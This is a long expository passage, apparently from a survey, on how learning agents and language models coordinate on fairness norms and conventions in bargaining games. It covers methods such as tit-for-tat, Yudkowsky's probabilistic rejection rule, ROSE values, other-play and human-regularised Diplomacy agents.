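The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. In one, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. LOLA agents are not given a welfare function, so the researchers classified them by the kind of outcome they reached.

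The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts from a welfare function that the designer chooses. It trains one policy that maximises this function and another that minimises the other agent's reward. During play, the agent cooperates until it detects that the other agent has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and then punishes it for a while. Some of these agents maximised the sum of payoffs, while others maximised that sum minus a penalty for differences between the agents' recent rewards.

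Since the experiment was about disagreement over welfare functions, scoring the results by a single one would have taken sides. The researchers therefore gave each pair of policies π the score

max over w of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [max w − w(π_d)],

where w ranges over the welfare functions in the experiment, max w is the highest value that w can reach, and π_d is a complete failure to cooperate. A pair scores 1 if its outcome is the best possible under at least one of the functions. Matching at either concert therefore counts as full success.

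In the two games with one cooperative outcome, agents generally cooperated with partners trained separately. In the two lopsided games, cross-play scores were a little lower than self-play scores when the agents shared a welfare function and much lower when they didn't. The table shows the cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents in the lopsided Coin Game. The agents in the last row and column accept either welfare function.

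| First agent's rule | Second agent: sum | Second agent: sum with inequality penalty | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Sum with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different fairness rules scored 0.12 when the disadvantaged agent cared about equality and its partner maximised the sum, and 0.92 when they swapped rules. Given how the game works, the likely reason is that a disadvantaged agent that cares about equality sometimes takes a disagreement coin, which its partner treats as cheating and punishes. After the swap, the disadvantaged agent never takes the coin, though its partner would have allowed it, so there is nothing to punish. In the concert game, agents with different rules fail to meet in both arrangements.

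The evidence is stronger for tit-for-tat than for LOLA. In the lopsided Coin Game, LOLA agents mostly reached fairly equal outcomes, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the largest sum "utilitarian". Cross-play between these agents and the rest caused little additional loss. The researchers also discarded tit-for-tat agents that were meant to maximise the sum in the concert game but had settled on the equal outcome.

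Pairs of different models sometimes do better than pairs of identical ones. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) tested language models that could negotiate in words. In the most competitive setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 Mini reached 79.8% joint efficiency, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. When the models' goals were more compatible, the advantage of mixed pairs shrank and weaker models began to hold back stronger ones. Unlike the agents of Stastny and colleagues, these models had not developed a private convention by practising with a partner, so they had less to lose by switching to another.

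### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues proposed "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of tit-for-tat has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. An agent using it starts with one of these functions and picks again at random if the other agent seems to be following a different one from the set. It punishes only behaviour that none of its acceptable functions can explain.

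If two agents each accept both concert rules and notice a mismatch immediately, they have an even chance of matching each time they choose, so they lose only one round on average. The method also works if only one agent is flexible, because that agent keeps choosing until it finds the other's rule. The agents will never match if they accept no rule in common, for example if one accepts only the largest sum and the other accepts only equal payoffs.

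Flexibility can also be a disadvantage, because a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one always ends up following the inflexible agent's rule. The average payoffs in the concert game, excluding the few rounds lost at the start, are as follows.

| | Column agent accepts both rules | Column agent insists on equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent accepts both rules | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Row agent insists on the largest sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

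Each company does better with an inflexible agent if it expects the other's agent to be flexible, and with a flexible agent if it expects the other's to be inflexible. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both to choose flexible agents, and the companies face a new bargaining problem when they decide which rules their agents should accept.

Stastny and colleagues show that better programming can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose the row agent's policy belongs to an equilibrium at Bach and the column agent's policy to an equilibrium at Stravinsky. The row agent can't get more than 2 from this partner, because the partner's policy belongs to an equilibrium in which going to Stravinsky is already the row agent's best reply. Likewise, the column agent can't get more than 1. If either agent does better than this, at least one of the policies no longer belongs to an equilibrium, and its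 partner could gain by changing strategy. Two stubborn agents can also do much worse, and in this game they get nothing.

Current language models may be among the more flexible parties. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents, which calculate the best move from explicit probabilities, bargained aggressively and often rejected offers. People made strategic concessions motivated by fairness norms, while the language models accepted most offers. The three groups could still reach similar total gains, so measuring only totals might not show how easily a partner could exploit one of them.

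Agents that can talk might settle on a rule before they bargain. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate about the properties a good rule should have. Similarly, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents based on language models make commitments to each other in terms of shared values. It leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to act on principle, which an inflexible agent would have a strong incentive to do.

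### Accepting an unfair offer only sometimes

Baumann argues that agents with different ideas of fairness should still be able to cooperate partially by using proportionate punishments that don't end the relationship. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested a way to do this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013).

In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each if they cooperate throughout and 8 each if they betray each other throughout. One agent demands to betray the other once without retaliation, which would give it 14 points and the other agent 9. An agent that accepts because 9 is better than 8 will get the same demand from everyone who can predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it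 would have done under the fair one. If the fair result is 12 each, the agent can safely accept 10 while the other gets 11, because the other gains nothing by asking for more.

In the ultimatum game, a responder can apply this principle by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose the players divide 10 dollars and the responder considers 5 each fair. If the proposer offers s dollars, where s is less than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/(10 − s). A proposer who offers 4 and keeps 6 then succeeds slightly less than 5/6 of the time, and so averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars. The same limit applies to every offer below 5, so the proposer never gains on average by asking for more than half.

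The Arbital encyclopedia's article *ultimatum game* sets out this proposal and compares it with how often people accepted each offer in one experiment.

| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule: chance of acceptance (just under) | Yudkowsky's rule: responder's average | People: acceptance rate | People: proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% (exactly) | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 3.33 | 79% | 4.74 |
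| 3 | 71.4% | 2.14 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.56 | 20% | 1.80 |

A responder with a fixed threshold of 5 dollars also gives proposers a reason to offer 5, but gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes that 4 is fair and won't go higher. Under Yudkowsky's rule, that proposer averages 5 dollars and the responder 3.33, so together they lose only 1.67 of the 10. A fixed threshold is especially wasteful when the disagreement is tiny, since the responder would refuse even 4.99.

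The people in the table punished low offers much more harshly than Yudkowsky's rule requires. On average, a proposer got roughly as much as they had offered. The Arbital article suggests that this harshness may make sense in a population where some responders are lenient. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 70% of the time, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but lenient responders accept it 90% of the time, which earns the proposer $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is lenient, offering $3 earns more than offering $5. A responder who cannot be sure how others behave therefore needs to reject low offers noticeably more often than the rule requires.

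Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful variant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. Each player names a fair division, and each then receives what the other considers fair for them. If the first player thinks 6 and 4 dollars is fair and the second thinks 5 and 5 is, the first gets 5, the second gets 4 and only 1 dollar is lost. However, the division a player names no longer affects their own payoff, so they have no incentive either to exaggerate or to be fair. Another commenter pointed out that a spiteful player could name a division that hurts the other without losing anything themselves. With a small penalty for unfair demands, as in Yudkowsky's version, the spiteful player would lose money too.

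### Where probabilistic rejection runs into trouble

In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), Mikhail Samin extends the rule to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Samin's version, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and a fair agreement is worth 2. A driver facing someone who has committed to going straight should swerve with 97% probability. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the fair 2. Swerving with this probability is far better than never swerving, but it leaves a 3% chance of a crash, which may be too high when failure would be catastrophic.

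The rule can also recover less in lopsided games than in the ultimatum game. Suppose the column agent considers equal payoffs fair but meets a row agent that always goes to Bach. To keep the row agent's average payoff below 2, the column agent can go to Bach at most slightly less than half the time. The row agent then averages about 2 and the column agent about 0.5.

Commenters on Samin's post raised the more practical problem that people make second offers. If the responder judges each offer separately, a proposer can start very low and gradually raise the offer until the responder accepts. If the responder instead refuses every later offer below 5 dollars, the proposer can first try to keep 9 dollars and settle for 5 if that fails. If the first attempt has roughly even odds of success, the proposer averages about 7 dollars. Samin's answer is to reject all early offers and use the random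 rule only for the final one. This doesn't help a responder decide whether a better offer is a tactic or a sincere response to new information.

Another commenter questioned why the responder's policy should take priority. The responder wants a policy that doesn't depend on the proposer's commitments, so that the proposer adapts to it. But the proposer has the same reason to ignore the responder's policy and demand 6. If both reason this way, they repeatedly risk getting nothing. The rule limits the losses when this happens, but that doesn't explain why the proposer should be the one to back down. The Arbital article also acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice.

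### The ROSE value

Yudkowsky's rule assumes that each party already has a fair division in mind. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, from 2022, is an attempt to calculate such a division without rewarding threats. In the simplest form, two players can pay each other money, and the calculation averages what each would get from moving first and from moving second.

In the lopsided concert game, suppose the row agent moves first and commits to Bach. The column agent's best reply is Bach, which gives it 1 and the row agent 4. Suppose instead that the column agent moves first and commits to Stravinsky. If the row agent also goes to Stravinsky, each gets 2. Going to Bach together would give them a total of 5, so the row agent offers to do that, ensures that the column agent still gets 2, and keeps 3. The average of (4, 1) and (3, 2) is (3.5, 1.5). To reach this split, both agents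 go to Bach and the row agent pays the column agent 0.5.

Combining the ideas of Yudkowsky and Armstrong gives the same answer. The row agent allows the column agent no more than 1, and the column agent allows the row agent no more than 3. That leaves 1 of the total of 5, which they split equally.

The ROSE value is meant to prevent an agent from gaining simply by being able to harm the other, which an older method, the CoCo value, allows. The CoCo value divides the largest total equally, then adjusts the shares according to how each player would fare if both tried to get as far ahead of the other as possible. In the concert game it gives both agents 2.5. If the column agent acquires a button that destroys 3 units of the row agent's payoff without reducing its own, the CoCo value changes to 1 for the row agent and 4 for the column agent. The ROSE value stays at 3.5 for the row agent and 1.5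 for the column agent. Pressing the button would lower the total and the row agent's best alternative by the same amount, so the column agent could extract no more than before.

The protection is incomplete, because a player who can make a threat conditional, harming the other only if the other refuses to give way, may still profit from it, although the profit depends on what the threatener stands to gain and not on how much harm it could do. When the players can't pay each other, a bargaining game can also have several ROSE solutions. The players must then choose among them, which is the kind of problem the method was supposed to solve. A player who has never heard of the ROSE value has no reason to treat its answer as fair.

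### Reducing the cost of disagreement

Another approach is designed for parties who may never agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AI systems that each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before learning that the other has done the same. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves both better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, the two systems could keep their demands and their ideas of fairness, but agree to settle any conflict by honouring the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

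*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) summarises a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who construct strategies for agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other. These strategies guarantee each agent at least as much as it would get from its least preferred agreement. In the lopsided concert game, this would mean at least 2 for the row agent and 1 for the column agent, even if they insist on different rules.

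These guarantees depend on assumptions that DiGiovanni wants to relax. Two agents might insist on different safe improvements and so recreate the original problem. They might also demand more because failure has become less harmful, just as insured drivers may take more risks. An agent that would have demanded 50% might now demand 60%. To rule this out, each agent has to verify what the other would have done under different circumstances. Programs that can inspect each other's code may be able to do this, but a person can't offer the same kind of proof.

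### What an agent must know about the other party's payoffs

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules require both parties' payoffs in a common unit. The ROSE value requires this too, along with a list of everything each party could do. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules allow the units to differ, but the agent has to know what the other party would get without a deal. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the agent also has to know the most the other party could gain.

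The tit-for-tat agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments fully knew each other's rewards, both in training and in play. Without this knowledge, they could not have distinguished a partner with a different idea of fairness from one that was cheating. Stastny and colleagues consider the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic, partly because people have reasons to hide their preferences.

A responder with a fixed threshold only has to look at the offer, but one who must choose the right probability of acceptance also needs to know how much the proposer would gain from the offer compared with a fair deal. Samin recommends that a responder who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs refuse a threat, and that one who knows something about them give in only with a probability low enough that the other side is sure not to gain by making the threat.

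An example from the Arbital article shows how much can depend on this knowledge. A used car is worth 5,000 dollars to its seller and 8,000 to the only buyer in town. If the seller's agent thinks they should split the 3,000 gain equally, it considers 6,500 a fair price. A buyer who insists on 6,000 would gain 2,000 instead of 1,500, so the agent should accept with a probability just under 75%, which brings the buyer's average gain below 1,500. But if the buyer convinces the agent that the car is worth only 7,000 to them, 6,000 looks fair, the agent always accepts, and the buyer gains 2,000. According to the article, Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can both always be efficient and remove every incentive to lie about one's preferences. Yudkowsky's rule gives up some efficiency to discourage unfair demands, but the buyer can still gain by understating the car's value.

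## Training agents to follow human conventions

Agents could avoid many of these disagreements by following the convention that people already use. Self-play, the usual way of training agents for games, gives them no incentive to do so, because their reward depends only on how well they coordinate with their training partners.

### How self-play settles on a convention

Suppose two agents learn the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky by playing each other. Let p be the probability that the row agent books Bach and q the probability that the column agent does. By the earlier calculation, Bach is better for the row agent by 3q − 2(1 − q), or 5q − 2. For the column agent, Bach is better by 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. Learning raises each probability when Bach is better and lowers it when Bach is worse. If each probability changes in proportion to the difference, their sum changes in proportion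 to

(5q − 2) + (5p − 3) = 5(p + q − 1).

If the sum starts above 1, it grows until both agents always book Bach, and if it starts below 1, it shrinks until both always book Stravinsky. Agents that start at 0.52 and 0.49 end up at Bach, while agents that start at 0.51 and 0.48 end up at Stravinsky. The starting values are usually random, so the convention the agents learn usually depends on chance. Both pairs then earn the maximum total of 5 in every round, so their self-play scores can't be used to predict whether either agent would choose the same concert as a person who already has habits.

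In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten agents in a traffic game. The agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent did well in its own group but worse in a group that drove on the other side.

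In chess or two-player poker, an arbitrary choice of equilibrium does no harm because one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy, however strange its moves look, guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. This guarantee no longer holds when players also need each other's help.

### Diplomacy without talking

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack only if the supporting order exactly matches that attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they negotiate through moves alone and have to guess which attack an ally plans.

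*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA, which was trained with no human data. On each turn, DORA computed an approximate equilibrium among a set of promising moves, played it, and used the result to improve its estimates. In a two-player version of the game, it scored 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. The table shows very different results from the seven-player game, in which a single agent played against six copies of another. Equally good players would score 14.3% each. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one move ahead.

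| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent that started from human play | 2.2% |

Skill alone cannot explain these scores. Six DORAs easily beat a lone SearchBot, but a lone DORA did worse than average among six SearchBots. DORAs from two training runs that differed only in their random seeds also did badly against each other. Each run seems to have reached its own equilibrium, in which outsiders do badly.

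Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this with people in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people who did not know which player was the agent. DORA's average score was 13%, which ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, which trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from human play, averaged 27% and 26%. A simpler agent that learned the best reply to a model of human play averaged 23%. Each agent played 50 games, so the margins of error are about 4 points. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the three agents trained with reference to human play outperform DORA than that any of the three outperforms the others.

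Diplomacy players coordinate on whom to attack and where, and have no money to divide fairly, so the scores are evidence about conventions in general, not fairness in particular. Still, an agent that can't guess which attack its ally will support has the same problem as one that can't guess whether a person will ask for 5 dollars or 6.

### Other-play

One response is to train agents that need no arbitrary convention in the first place. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, start with the rules of a game and a list of its symmetries, meaning ways of relabelling situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that maximises J(π₁, π₂), their average reward together. Other-play instead maximises

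E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In practice, each agent trains in its own randomly relabelled copy of the game, so the agents cannot come to rely on labels.

Suppose two players must pull the same one of ten levers to score. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so they score 1 point with their training partners but usually nothing with strangers. Other-play keeps shuffling the nine levers, so agents that aim for one of them match only a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever stays in place because no other lever is worth 0.9, so agents that choose it score 0.9 every time. Team reasoning similarly led to choosing the 9 among the 10s in Bardsley's experiment. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026)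 includes a small card game with a similar choice between two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

Other-play therefore discards cues such as the word "heads" or the letter X and keeps cues that come from payoffs, which can include equality. Hu and colleagues designed the method for games in which both players receive the same reward, but *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents with separate rewards. The three circles from Trento paid 10 and 9, 9 and 10, and 9 and 9. Swapping the two players and also the first two circles leaves this game unchanged. Agents that aim for the first circle, without knowing whether their partner has made this swap, match half the time and average 4.75. On the equal circle they always match and get 9. Other-play favours the equal circle because it is unique rather than because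 it is fair, and does so only if the designer counts swapping the players as a symmetry.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. The best possible score is 25. Swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used colour swaps as the symmetry. They also tried giving agents the extra task of predicting whether a card was safe to play or discard.

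| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had invented private codes. One used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

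Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on 2. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with separately trained copies of itself, so even good cross-play scores among agents can overstate how well an agent will do with people.

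People use labels to coordinate, but other-play doesn't. An agent that chose X would match 76% of Crawford's players when the payoffs are equal, while an other-play agent would treat the letters alike and match half the time. People also don't always use payoffs as other-play does. In the Trento game with two circles that paid 10 to each player and one that paid 9 to each, only 13.5% chose the 9. An other-play agent would choose the 9 and average about 1.20 euros with these players. It would average about 4.30 euros by choosing either of the 10s, if the remaining players split evenly between them.

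Someone also has to supply the list of symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding symmetries is computationally hard. They got competitive Hanabi scores without a list by training several levels of level-k players at the same time. Hu and colleagues' earlier attempt at level-k training got very low scores.

Even a complete list may not be enough. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds. Once two agents have matched in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Each plan is optimal under other-play, but an agent that repeats will fail to match a partner that switches. Most people would presumably repeat what had just worked, but the objective doesn't favour that. Seier and colleagues found a similar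 problem when they rewarded agents only for agreeing with their neighbours. The agents could all follow their private information about the right answer or all go against it, and relabelling the answers ruled out neither strategy.

### A small sample of human behaviour

If the aim is to join an existing group, watching the group is more direct. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, adds to self-play a set D of observations, each of which records a situation s and the action a that a member of the group took in it. Agent i maximises

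J_i(π) + λ · Σ log π_i(a | s),

where the sum runs over the observations of players in its position, and π_i(a | s) is the probability that its policy gives to the observed action. The first term rewards doing well in the game. The second rewards acting as the group does, and λ sets its weight.

A few observations can be enough because they only have to start the agents on the right side of a dividing line. Suppose the two concert-goers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 of booking Bach. These sum to less than 1, so self-play alone would lead both agents to Stravinsky. If observations of people raise the row agent's probability to 0.7, the sum becomes 1.1, and ordinary learning then leads both agents to Bach. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a general version of this for games in which the reward for following a convention rises as the partner comes closer to following it. Using observed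 actions this way never removes a starting point that leads to the group's convention, and the right observation adds new ones.

In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for the newcomer to learn to drive on the correct side of the road. An agent that only imitated those 20 actions drove badly. Self-play can teach an agent to steer, avoid collisions and reach its destination, so it needs the observations only to learn whether to drive on the left or the right.

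A second game had many more possible conventions. A speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes. In principle, seeing each landmark named once would reveal the code. Imitation was enough for the speaker, which only had to pick the right symbol. The listener also had to learn to move, and with imitation alone it did very badly even with hundreds of observations. When training combined observations with self-play, relatively few observations were enough.

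The third game was a Stag Hunt, where two agents could collect plants worth 1 or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 each. A lone hunter got nothing from the stag, so agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together. Agents often learned to hunt when given a moderate number of observations of a hunting partner. Human data could therefore help agents learn a good convention that they would almost never discover by themselves.

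The groups in these experiments were all made up of trained agents that already followed a stable convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich left conflicts of interest to later work, and fairness makes the data harder to use. A thousand equal splits between people in identical positions cannot show whether they follow the egalitarian, Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because each rule recommends half. The agent would learn more from a single division in a game where the players' positions differ.

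The ultimatum game poses another problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich require best replies at every point in the game, as in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and this requirement rules out the fair outcome when responders care only about money. Observations could at first lead an agent to reject low offers. But they suggest reducing λ to zero during training if the extra term might create false equilibria, and an agent that still received an occasional low offer would then learn to accept it.

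### Staying close to human play

Human-regularised learning keeps the pull towards human behaviour in place. The designer first trains a model to imitate people, which gives an anchor policy τ, and then has the agent maximise

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ), where D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log [π(a)/τ(a)].

Here u(π) is the agent's expected reward given how the others play. The quantity D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the agent acts exactly as the model predicts people would, and becomes large when the agent often does things that people hardly ever do. For a single choice, the best policy is

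π(a) proportional to τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ).

The agent starts from the human probabilities and shifts them towards actions with higher reward. A larger λ makes this shift smaller, so the agent acts more like people.

In the ultimatum game data in the Arbital article, people accepted 27% of offers of 2 dollars out of 10. Accepting pays the responder 2 dollars more than rejecting, so the formula gives the following results.

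| Weight λ, in dollars | Agent accepts an offer of $2 | Proposer's average from offering $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 27% | $2.16 |
| 10 | 31% | $2.49 |
| 2 | 50% | $4.01 |
| 1 | 73% | $5.86 |
| 0.5 | 95% | $7.62 |

When λ is 1, the agent still refuses more than a quarter of these offers, but a proposer who has noticed this earns more on average by offering 2 dollars than 5. So a moderately human-like responder can lose all the benefit of the human norm.

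In their 2022 work on Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values. Their agent, Diplodocus, modeled the other players as a mixture of types, some close to the human model and some more focused on winning. It chose its own moves using a very low λ, usually 0.0001 on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. It therefore predicted that people would follow human conventions and looked for the most profitable reply. In a game of alliances, that reply often involves cooperating in the way people expect. The three expert players who reviewed the games each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to work with.

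The same design would behave less consistently in the ultimatum game, where the agent would profit from the human norm as a proposer without following it as a responder. When proposing, it would predict that people often refuse low offers and would offer $5, which earns $4.80 on average in the Arbital data, slightly more than any other offer. When responding, it would accept almost anything.

Giving an agent human habits only at the start of training works less well than maintaining them throughout. In Diplomacy, starting from human play gave only a small advantage, though *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) may be right to argue that starting from a model of observed behaviour can only make self-play more likely to find the right convention. Against a varied population of other agents, DORA scored 13%, an agent that started from human play and then trained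 freely scored 15%, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The agent that started from human play became worse at predicting human moves as it trained.

Learning the anchor also takes much more data than learning a choice between left and right. For *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an earlier imitation model on more than 150,000 human games, and few kinds of bargaining have that much recorded data.

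### Rewarding equality directly

A designer with no such record could build fairness into the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to groups of N learning agents:

U_i = r_i − a/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − b/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0).

The sums run over the other agents. As before, a is the dislike of being behind and b is the dislike of being ahead. Agents in these games collect rewards at different times, so the two penalties are based on differences between running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

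Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns the cleaner nothing directly. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. In both games, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to take away 50 from another agent. Ordinary learning agents did poorly in both.

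When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them took on the cleaning in Cleanup and the group earned much more. Disliking being behind did not help there, because punishing an idle agent does not teach it to clean. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind protected the apples by fining agents that took too many, although the group lost a lot to fines. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality penalties, the benefits disappeared. The penalties therefore helped partly by immediately warning agents about damage that would otherwise have reduced their rewards only much later.

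An agent with this reward acts on a preference rather than a convention. The dictators in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment shared according to what they believed others did, but the agent's a and b stay the same whatever other people do or expect. If a group customarily divides a tax in proportion to income, an inequity-averse agent will still push for equal payments.

A preference also does not necessarily select an equilibrium. In the ten-dollar game, a player with a = 1 prefers no deal to getting 3 dollars while the other player gets 7. That leaves three of the eleven exact splits, in which one player gets 4, 5 or 6 dollars, and the players still have to choose among them. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. At a = 5, only the equal split remains, but the agent rejects anything below 5/11 of the total, or about 45%, so it would turn down 4.50 dollars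 out of 10, an offer people almost always accept.

Hughes and colleagues describe agents that dislike being ahead of others as quite exploitable, and nearly every agent in the group had to share this preference before cooperation appeared. If a company's agent felt this kind of "guilt", any partner that did not would gain at the company's expense.

Developers who fine-tune a language model to bargain face the same choice of objectives. They commonly use a penalty like D to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, but this keeps it close to human fairness norms only to the extent that the earlier version bargains like people do. If they reward the model only for the money it wins against copies of itself, it can drift to a private convention, as DORA did. If they add a penalty for inequality, they have to choose a, b and the unit of comparison, and the model may insist on equality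 when the people it bargains with expect something else.

### Practising with many partners

Designers can train an agent to recognise whichever convention its partner uses, instead of choosing one in advance. They build a population of partners, then train the agent to maximise its average reward across that population. In Fictitious Co-Play, the population contains agents saved at different stages of self-play, so the new agent trains with both unskilled and skilled partners.

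Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that these partners never change their ways. An agent trained with them learns always to follow, even when its partner would happily have switched to something better for both. ConventionPlay adds partners that can adapt, in four steps:

1. Train a population by self-play and record how well every pair of agents does together.
2. Group agents with similar results, and treat each group as a convention.
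3. Train a second population in which each agent can adapt to several of the conventions but not all.
4. Train the final agent with both populations.

The final agent learns to test its partner. In a game where two players try to match over 20 rounds, it typically held out for a better convention for 3 to 6 rounds before giving in to a partner that would not switch, while most other agents gave in after 1 to 3. When conventions differed in value, this raised scores by 10–50% with adaptive partners and usually lowered them by up to 5% with rigid ones. The loss was sometimes larger, as in one version of a manufacturing game where the better ConventionPlay agent scored 74.3 with rigid partners against 81.3 for the best rival, though results varied widely between runs. When all conventions were equally good, testing the partner gave no consistent advantage.

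Every partner in these tests was artificial, and both players always received the same reward, so a convention that was better for one was better for both. In the lopsided concert game, the row agent earns most at Bach and the column agent at Stravinsky. If the row agent holds out for Bach for several rounds before accepting Stravinsky, it is bargaining for its own share rather than looking for an improvement that benefits both. As with Stastny's norm-adaptive agents, the more flexible party ends up with the other's choice.

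The mix of training partners also affects what the agent expects. Sriraman and colleagues gave every convention equal weight, which improved results by up to 40% in a test where partners were equally likely to use each one. People favor some conventions far more than others. Nearly all of Schelling's respondents claimed exactly half of 100 dollars, and an agent that considers a claim of 70 just as likely will waste time learning that it isn't.

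### Groups with different preferences

The composition of the group matters even more when its members want different conventions. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) trained 24 agents in an orchard with berries of five colours. An agent got 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster when more of them had the same colour, so every agent gained if the group replanted the orchard in a single colour, but the agents had different favourites. They learned by repeating actions that had earned points before, without planning.

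When there were four groups of six agents each, they planted over each other's berries and earned little. When one group was large enough, its colour could take over. In one long run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each group first planted its own colour. Later the blue group and then the yellow group began to plant red, the favourite colour of the group of 11. They gave up their own colours because sharing any colour was better for them than continued conflict.

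The outcome also depended on how strongly each group preferred its colour and on the orchard's starting colour. In a contest between 16 agents and 8, the smaller group could shift the orchard towards its own colour if it valued that colour highly enough. Agents that started in an entirely yellow orchard left it yellow, even when all 24 preferred red. These dynamics do not favour fair conventions, so a developer who trains agents in a mixed population may get reliable coordination on terms that suit the largest group, the group with the strongest preference or whichever group was there first.

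### Data, new games and changing norms

The methods differ in what they require from people and in what happens when circumstances change.

| Method | Human data | New game | Change in the human convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | None | Needs a list of symmetries and new training | Agent stays the same |
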